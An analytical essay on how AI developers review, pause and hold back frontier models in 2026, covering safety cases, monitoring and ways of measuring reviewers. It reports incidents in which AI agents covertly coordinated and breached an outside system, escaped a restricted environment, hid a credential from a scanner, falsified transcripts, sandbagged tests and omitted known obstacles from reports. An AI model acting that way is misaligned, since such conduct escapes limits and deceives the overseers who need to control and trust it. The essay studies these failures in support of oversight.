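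METR's investigators, who included a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they admit were often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says it notes any omission that is important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did in July, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of its missed warnings or show that the repairs will work.

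### Which review applied

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was using, the main gate came just before deployment, so a research model below the Critical level that nobody planned to sell could be dangerous and never go through it.

The framework's rule on large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability might have applied, since an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents is arguably large-scale use. But OpenAI also runs these evaluations to find out which safeguards a model needs, so it is hard to apply a rule that requires those safeguards first. Until the tests are finished, the practical solution is to assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as the best existing one.

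Some safeguards interfere with measurement. In later tests, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software from ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Adding them to every test might hide what the model could do for a criminal who removed them. A system that monitors an agent and alerts staff doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't make the agent less capable.

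OpenAI already had such a system. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which use AI to check a model's written reasoning and actions, covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many large training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is easier to detect an incident after studying it, so the monitors might do worse on the next one.

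The incident also supports reviewing a model during training. Much of the training was reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI later found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the research model's training runs. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which may have taught the model to try again. A test at the end of training would have detected this habit only after it was established.

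### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For models like Astra, the rule covers all tool use. The company also plans to test models for unwanted behaviour throughout their development, including models it uses only to train others.

The shift in the burden of proof is probably just as important. In June, staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is developing software that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers an alert.

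This will work only if false alarms are rare. Suppose an evaluation launches 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about one in 1,000. Staff would get 30 false alarms from a single evaluation and would soon start looking for reasons to dismiss them. If the monitor is wrong about one in 100,000, the chance of any false alarm is about 26%, and staff would find an alert much easier to take seriously.

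Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined by making one command look like another. All the examples were small, but a developer should keep a separate record of what each agent's computer did, where the agents can't reach it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added a safety review that takes place before employees put a model to practical use. This review would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the main model was still in research. The monitoring and the authority to stop a run matter more for a model at that stage.

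### The model that staff had to stop using

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it also published an account of a model for very long tasks. The company had withdrawn the model from its own staff and later restored their access. This was iterative review inside the company, with employees as the first users.

In one incident, according to OpenAI, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Instead of giving up, as earlier models had, the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

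Judging each action separately could miss such behaviour, because every step may look acceptable. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave staff a better view of the model's work.

OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system. It had no effect only because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

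Even limited internal use of a model can cause harm outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but others had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. This leak was harmless and perhaps helpful. If the model had published a working cyberattack, withdrawing the model would not have undone it.

### Conditions for restarting a training run

During its two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested its own research systems by attacking them, strengthened them, and moved staff to security and safety work. It kept the largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about how the models behaved.

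Doing small training runs before a large one is a sensible way to combine a gate with iteration, because the developer can learn from the small runs before committing to the large one. Some behaviour may appear only with more training, so the large run also needs points at which staff stop and test the latest checkpoint.

When OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, it kept some smaller experiments on hold. Its announcement mentions stricter security and safety requirements but doesn't specify what test result would have kept the large run on hold too, so outsiders can't judge how demanding those requirements were.

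OpenAI published one relevant result for Astra. In this test, models were given the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the attack, along with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known fault. But if there had been 100 such tests, seeing no attempts would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, 900 agents in an evaluation of 30,000 would try to break in, which is more than joined the attack on Hugging Face.

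### A safety case before training

A developer could make the conditions clearer by writing a safety case before each large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the argument has to rest on how the previous model behaved, what is new about the training method, how well the computers are isolated, and who will notice and stop a problem.

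The Hugging Face incident shows how such a document could fail. OpenAI had tested and validated the restricted environment, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A safety case written in May could truthfully have stated that the environment had passed its tests. A safety case should therefore also have to explain what would contain the agents if the environment failed. OpenAI's new design is meant to provide that containment through independent barriers around each workload and the wider network.

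The tasks also need checking. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who asked beforehand what an agent should do when it can't solve a task might have removed much of the incentive to cheat, for instance by rewarding agents for reporting that a task seems impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report this.

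Most importantly, the safety case should state what would invalidate it. If the argument depends on agents being isolated from one another, a single unauthorised message should stop the run and reopen the review. Under this rule, the team that saw the message board in late May would not have needed to decide how serious it was. The rule would cause some unnecessary stops, but a developer can limit the disruption by saving checkpoints often and pausing only the affected run.

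### Anthropic's earlier gates

Anthropic has also moved some of its controls to the period before release. Dario Amodei announced several of them on 30 November. One is a six-week delay to the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for a future model. Anthropic's hold on the general release of new frontier models is a separate measure. Press reports sometimes confused the measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

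| What has to wait | For how long | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | While testing continues | Anthropic has strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Using a new frontier model for research to make its successors more capable | 14 days after training | The 14 days pass |

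Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused the pretraining delay. Mathur describes how the company is using the time in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

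Anthropic is also assessing major changes to its training methods before adopting them, partly to check whether staff could still monitor the resulting model. This may be one of the more valuable gates, because a method that made models slightly more capable but their reasoning unreadable could disable the safeguard that both companies increasingly rely on.

The six weeks do fairly well by the earlier test of a worthwhile delay, because Anthropic is building new protections and not just repeating old checks. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the delay is narrower than the headlines suggest.

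The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It gives researchers some time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Anthropic calls the wait a trial and exempts safety and security work.

Anthropic's 14-day wait contains only ten working days, half the period that the European code gives as an example for evaluating a model. OpenAI's experience also suggests that two weeks may be too short. The first message between its agents dates from 12 May, and a team noticed the activity about two weeks later, but OpenAI didn't understand the problem until 68 days after the first message. The comparison is loose, because those agents were still in training and Anthropic's wait comes after training. It still suggests that the wait should last at least 14 days and end only when certain tests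 are complete. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

### What the waiting costs

How much work the company loses during the 14 days depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company loses just under three days' worth of work at the old speed. If it would double the speed, the company loses two weeks' worth. The rule therefore delays research most when the new model is a large improvement, which is when study is most needed and when a company will be most tempted to make an exception.

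Delaying pretraining sets a developer back more. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a 12-week delay did then.

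Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

The same post objects, more persuasively, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the dates and inspect a sample of the exempt projects. thezvi doubts that developers are giving these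 evaluators all the access they promised, partly because developers want to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI also reports that its pauses caused significant costs and delays to its research. It didn't restart its largest run until more than five weeks after it had traced the attack, which is close to the delay Anthropic chose in advance. This one comparison can't show that early caution prevents more disruption than it causes, since Anthropic may still have an incident and have to pause again. But the disruption an incident could cause is also relevant when a developer decides whether to plan a delay.

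### Whether careful developers lose to careless ones

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because it feared that less careful companies might take the lead, and the same concern applies to its current holds. Google, for example, kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and partisan article, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

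Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he thinks developers can slow down enough to manage the risks. He answers the objection mainly by arguing that rivals copy good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

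This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice and attract staff. OpenAI did pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Rivals have less reason to copy a long training delay, because they gain directly by refusing. Amodei also admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi goes further, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that it could set a good example from second place. He also finds the part of the objection about China fairly weak, because he thinks the American lead is large enough.

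Neither side has much evidence about how rivals respond. Google's releases don't show this, because Google had presumably planned them before Anthropic's announcement. Any shortening or lengthening of other developers' safety work over the following months would be more informative.

The objection also has less force when the developer spends the delay protecting its model from theft. A rival that steals the weights gets the benefit of the lead without doing the work. Suppose that a theft would wipe out a lead of six to 12 months. A six-week delay would then save as much of the lead, on average, as it used up if it lowered the chance of theft by about 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from one delay, but the restricted clusters and repaired software should protect later models too. If they protect four models equally well, the delay needs to lower the chance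 of theft by only about three to six points for each.

The competition argument is weakest against monitoring and the authority to stop a run, because these take much less time than a long hold. A developer that fears losing its lead could still have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. It would have lost a few days of testing and might have avoided a pause that lasted weeks.

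## Checking whether the review worked

Developers have now held back enough models that we can ask whether slower releases have been safer, but no one appears to have published a study testing whether longer review of frontier models leads to fewer problems after release. The only evidence is a handful of individual cases, which support the narrower claim that some holds gave a developer time to find or reduce a particular fault.

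### GPT-4 and the open-weight models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested the model adversarially, and OpenAI trained it to refuse many of the requests that had worked. The system card shows dangerous answers from an early version beside the launch version's refusals. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content.

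The work clearly changed how the model behaved. But the 82% figure comes from comparing two different models, so it doesn't measure what the seven months achieved. Some of the same training also made GPT-4 more useful, and OpenAI would presumably have spent that time anyway.

The hold was also incomplete. On launch day Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so some members of the public had been using a version of it since early February. Bing's most disturbing conversations therefore took place during the period counted as GPT-4's testing. In October 2023, researchers at Brown University reported that they could bypass the later safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

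OpenAI's open-weight model is a clearer case because the company gave different reasons for its two delays. In March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish the weights of a reasoning model within months. In June, he postponed the release until later in the summer for a reason unrelated to safety, saying researchers had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

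In its main safety test, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as a well-funded attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. It isn't clear how much of this work happened in the extra three weeks.

If the conclusion is right, the July delay was a false hold. It still seems to have been a good decision, because the release was irreversible and the test could have come out the other way. Within about two weeks of the launch, a researcher had published a retrained version of the smaller model with much of its safety training undone. OpenAI had assumed in its test that someone would do this, so it wasn't a missed hazard.

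### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

The clearest recent case of tests changing a release decision is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not release it. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope it had been given and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

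These faults came with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but it would carry on without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that was unsafe. A test that measured only task completion would have made the model look like a straightforward upgrade.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the behaviour, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model. The plan to reuse the base model may be why accounts of the decision differ. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* describes a delay, while most other reports describe a cancellation. Anyone counting holds has to decide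 whether to treat this one as a delay or a cancellation.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. The results are mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on what the company calls blocker deception.

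That closely resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.2 is much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6, or perhaps the fault mostly remained. The card's main comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show which is true. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, which would be some of the best evidence anywhere of what holding back a release achieved.

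Review did lead to at least one other change. OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted what they refuse. thezvi says this partly fixed the problem. He also argues that similar alignment scores probably hide a decline, because newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI did see more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. His conclusion is plausible, but confirming it would require a test that the model doesn't recognise.

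### Anthropic's hold on general releases

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it can improve the classifiers it uses as a safeguard against misuse. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The reasoning is sound. If a new model can do twice as much damage with each dangerous request that gets through, the classifier has to miss half as many to keep the expected harm the same. But in the explanation, Amodei doesn't say how good the classifiers are or need to be. The hold also hasn't stopped every release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei described the pause.

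Nobody can yet say whether this is a false hold. When it ends, Anthropic could publish the share of attacks the old and new classifiers missed, and the share of harmless requests each blocked. The attacks should include some invented after the repair, since a classifier will do well on the examples its designers used to fix it.

Anthropic's earlier hold, on Mythos, lasted from February to June, according to an October X post by Amodei that Tech Trenches reported. He wrote that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The hold ended with the release of Fable 5, but it didn't prevent the bypass that Amazon's researchers soon found.

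### Fast releases with thin or late reports

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a system card. It called the release experimental and said it had tested the model for safety. A six-page report followed about three weeks later, and specialists complained that it was too sparse to show whether Google had kept its safety promises. In June a fuller report disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks in Google's framework. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

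xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible and reckless. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't publish the results at the time. Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When they asked for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler", having found a joke about an earlier version of Grok online. xAI changed the model's instructions within a week and published a model card in late August.

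A late report doesn't prove that the review was poor. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as carefully as its competitors tested their models, and no widely known disaster followed. A system card probably wouldn't have mentioned the surname problem, because system cards concentrate on weapons, hacking and deliberate misuse. The main drawback of a late report is that outsiders can't point out a missing test while there is still time to run it.

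| Release | Delay | Stated reason | What review found | What changed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About seven months after training | To make it safer and better aligned | Early versions answered dangerous requests | More refusals | Jailbreaks, including by translation |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | About three weeks, after an earlier delay for research | Weights can't be recalled | Below High even after hostile fine-tuning | Better test method; no known change to the models | Altered copies with weaker safeguards |
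| Mythos and Fable 5, June 2026 | About four months | Danger from its hacking ability | It could exploit unknown flaws | Trusted partners first; stronger filters for the public | Bypass within three days, then a recall |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Parts of development and release, for weeks | Possible Critical cyber ability | Working attacks on real software | Some functions withheld, more monitoring | More unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI simulations |
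| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Never released; successor on 17 November | Exceeding scope, inaccurate reports | Worse than its predecessor on both | More training for the successor | Successor still omits known obstacles |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Open-ended | Misuse classifiers not good enough | The same | Work on the classifiers | Not yet released |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None known; report three weeks late | Experimental release | Little published at launch | Not known | No widely known serious incident |
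| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | Trial users liked it | Some testers felt uneasy | Nothing before launch | Flattery, then a rollback |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None known; model card six weeks late | None given | Nothing published at launch | Not known | Offensive answers, fixed with new instructions |

The UK AISI result for GPT-6 Astra comes from simulations that attacked no real systems, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out.

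### Why the cases can't settle the question

Developers hold the models that worry them, so the models held longest include some with the most alarming problems. Counting only the last column could therefore make holds look useless or even harmful. Suppose 30% of worrying models have a serious flaw, compared with 5% of the rest, and a hold halves the risk. If the developer holds every worrying model, 15% of held models will cause trouble, compared with 5% of the rest. The held models will look three times as dangerous even though the holds halved their risk. Carpenter's critics raised the same difficulty about drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline.

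The table can't include any harm that holding GPT-6.1 Astra prevented, because no one can know whether the model would have only annoyed customers or deleted their files.

Developers also choose which reasons to give for a delay, and "safety" sounds better than "the model wasn't ready". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, so the company had a reason to look careful. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed and some experts thought overblown. Amodei denied that an incident prompted the training delay, but outsiders can't check this.

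The number of problems people find depends partly on how hard they look. Thousands of people try to break each new flagship model, while a flaw in an obscure one can go unnoticed for a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro's clean record in the table is therefore weak evidence that it was safer than Fable 5.

Even without these distortions, the table's nine rows would be too few to compare fast and slow releases. If 20% of fast releases and 10% of slow ones led to a serious problem, researchers would need about 200 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

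A better study would look for differences in review time that have nothing to do with the model's risk, as Cohen and colleagues did with drugs approved in December. Developers like to launch products at their own conferences, so researchers could check whether models released just before one have more problems than models released at other times. Better still, a large developer could run an experiment on its small updates. If it ships 400 a year, it could give a random half of them two extra days of review and count the confirmed faults in each half. This would put nobody at much risk, because the developer could reverse any of the updates. It wouldn't show whether long holds work for frontier models, but it would give some evidence of what extra review time does.

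### Misses, false holds and changed decisions

A developer can learn much more about its own review process than outsiders can. The obvious measure is the number of hazards the review missed in each release. To compare releases, the developer should count over a fixed period, such as 90 days, and record how many people used the model and how many were trying to break it. Without these records, the developer could lower its count just by searching less, and the review would seem to have improved.

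For each miss, someone should then check whether the reviewers had evidence of the hazard. With GPT-4o, OpenAI knew of its testers' unease but gave it too little weight. With Fable 5, testing apparently never turned up the bypass. A developer whose misses are mostly like GPT-4o's needs better judgement or a stronger veto, while one whose misses are mostly like Fable 5's needs different tests.

False holds are harder to count, but the developer can use old cases to measure how often reviewers object without good reason. It takes the files of earlier models that have behaved well for a year, removes the names and dates, and mixes them with current work. If reviewers object to three of 20 of these files, their false-objection rate is roughly 15%. Some reviewers will recognise an old model, so this works best with minor versions that nobody remembers.

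The developer should also record how often review changes a decision. Before each review, the product team writes down what it would release, to whom and when, and someone later compares this with what happened. Without the earlier note, people tend to misremember the change as something they had always planned. The change to OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra would count as large, since the company had a launch month and two products in mind. Adding a paragraph to the system card would hardly count.

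### Time to detection and rollback

The time a developer takes to correct a mistake should start when the fault first affects anything, not when somebody notices it. It also helps to separate noticing from acting:

| Incident | Until the first warning | From the warning to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Training agent reached an outside chatbot, September 2026 | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours until the run stopped |
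| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | About two days | A partial fix that night, then about a day for the rollback |
| Message board used by OpenAI's agents, May 2026 | About two weeks | About eight weeks until OpenAI understood the problem |

The September figures come from Mint, which says the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. About nine-tenths of that incident came after the alert, so a faster monitor could have saved 15 minutes at most. Giving the person on duty clearer authority to stop the run might have saved two hours. It's unclear whether the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply.

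Averages of these times are too low because they leave out faults that nobody has discovered yet. If a developer catches nine faults in an hour each and a tenth has been running unnoticed for 60 days, the average is still one hour. When someone finds the tenth fault, the average jumps to about six days. Developers should therefore correct old figures and report the worst case alongside the average.

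### Planted flaws

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to plant flaws and see which ones they find. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and letting supervisors see which ones the screeners miss.

In a similar experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but the teams had been asked to look for something concerning, while reviewers of a real release mostly expect to find nothing. To make the test more realistic, a developer should mix a few flawed files with many clean ones and not tell reviewers which ones contain a planted flaw.

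Some useful planted problems need no special training. Someone could attach test results from the wrong checkpoint and see whether any signer asks about them. They could also submit a well-argued objection from a junior tester and check whether it reaches the person who makes the final decision, since engineers' objections to the Challenger launch never reached the officials who made that decision.

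If reviewers catch eight of ten planted flaws, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they catch 32 of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%. A developer would need a year or more to plant 40 flaws without annoying the people involved. Planted flaws also tend to be easier to find than natural ones, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of.

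A developer can use planted flaws and the old clean files to measure its own error rates, which can then replace the invented ones used earlier. Planted flaws also show whether reviewers share a blind spot. If three reviewers each miss 30% of the planted flaws, and their misses are independent, all three should miss the same flaw only about 2.7% of the time. If all three miss the same 15% of the flaws, they almost certainly share a blind spot.

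The model with the planted flaw must be a separate copy that can't be released by accident, and the file needs a hidden label so that nobody holds back a real launch because of that flaw.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A developer can also compare two separate reviews to estimate how many real flaws its reviewers missed. Ecologists invented this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks. In 1992 engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied the method to faults in software designs.

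Suppose one review finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and ten of them are the same. Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws. The second review caught ten of the 20 flaws that the first had found, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, the total is 30:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

About five flaws therefore remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be from 25 to about 36, so reviewers may have missed between zero and about 11. The estimate also depends on which findings count as matches. If two reports counted as the same flaw actually describe different ones, the overlap falls to nine and the estimated number missed rises from five to about seven.

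The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the reviews are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Suppose there are ten obvious flaws, of which each review finds nine, and 35 subtle ones, of which the first review finds 11 and the second finds six. The reviews would again find 20 and 15 flaws, with about ten in common, most of them obvious. The formula would still give five missed flaws, but the true number would be 20.

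Flaws that neither review could detect make this worse, because they don't affect the calculation. If both reviews use the same tests on a model that recognises those tests, they may agree almost perfectly and produce an estimate of missed flaws close to zero. But if one team looks only at biology and the other only at hacking, they will find few of the same flaws, and the formula will greatly overstate the total. The two teams should cover the same risks using different methods, and shouldn't see each other's findings until both have finished.

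Reviews of the same model can reach different conclusions. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, it found little progress overall and a slight decline on some tests. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to thezvi, who suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Whatever the explanation, a developer with only one of these reviews would have been far too confident in the result.

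A low estimate of missed flaws should therefore never be enough to approve a release, but a high one is a good reason to keep testing. Suppose a developer has agreed beforehand to release a model only if it expects at most two undiscovered flaws of a certain severity. If it estimates five, which is probably too low, people with new methods should review the model again.

After release, the developer can check the review against user reports. If users report 12 serious flaws in the first three months and the reviewers had already listed nine of them, the review caught about 75% of the flaws that users can notice. If the reviewers caught 95% of the planted flaws but only 75% of the ones users reported, the planted flaws are too easy to find, and someone should base the next ones on the three flaws the reviewers missed.
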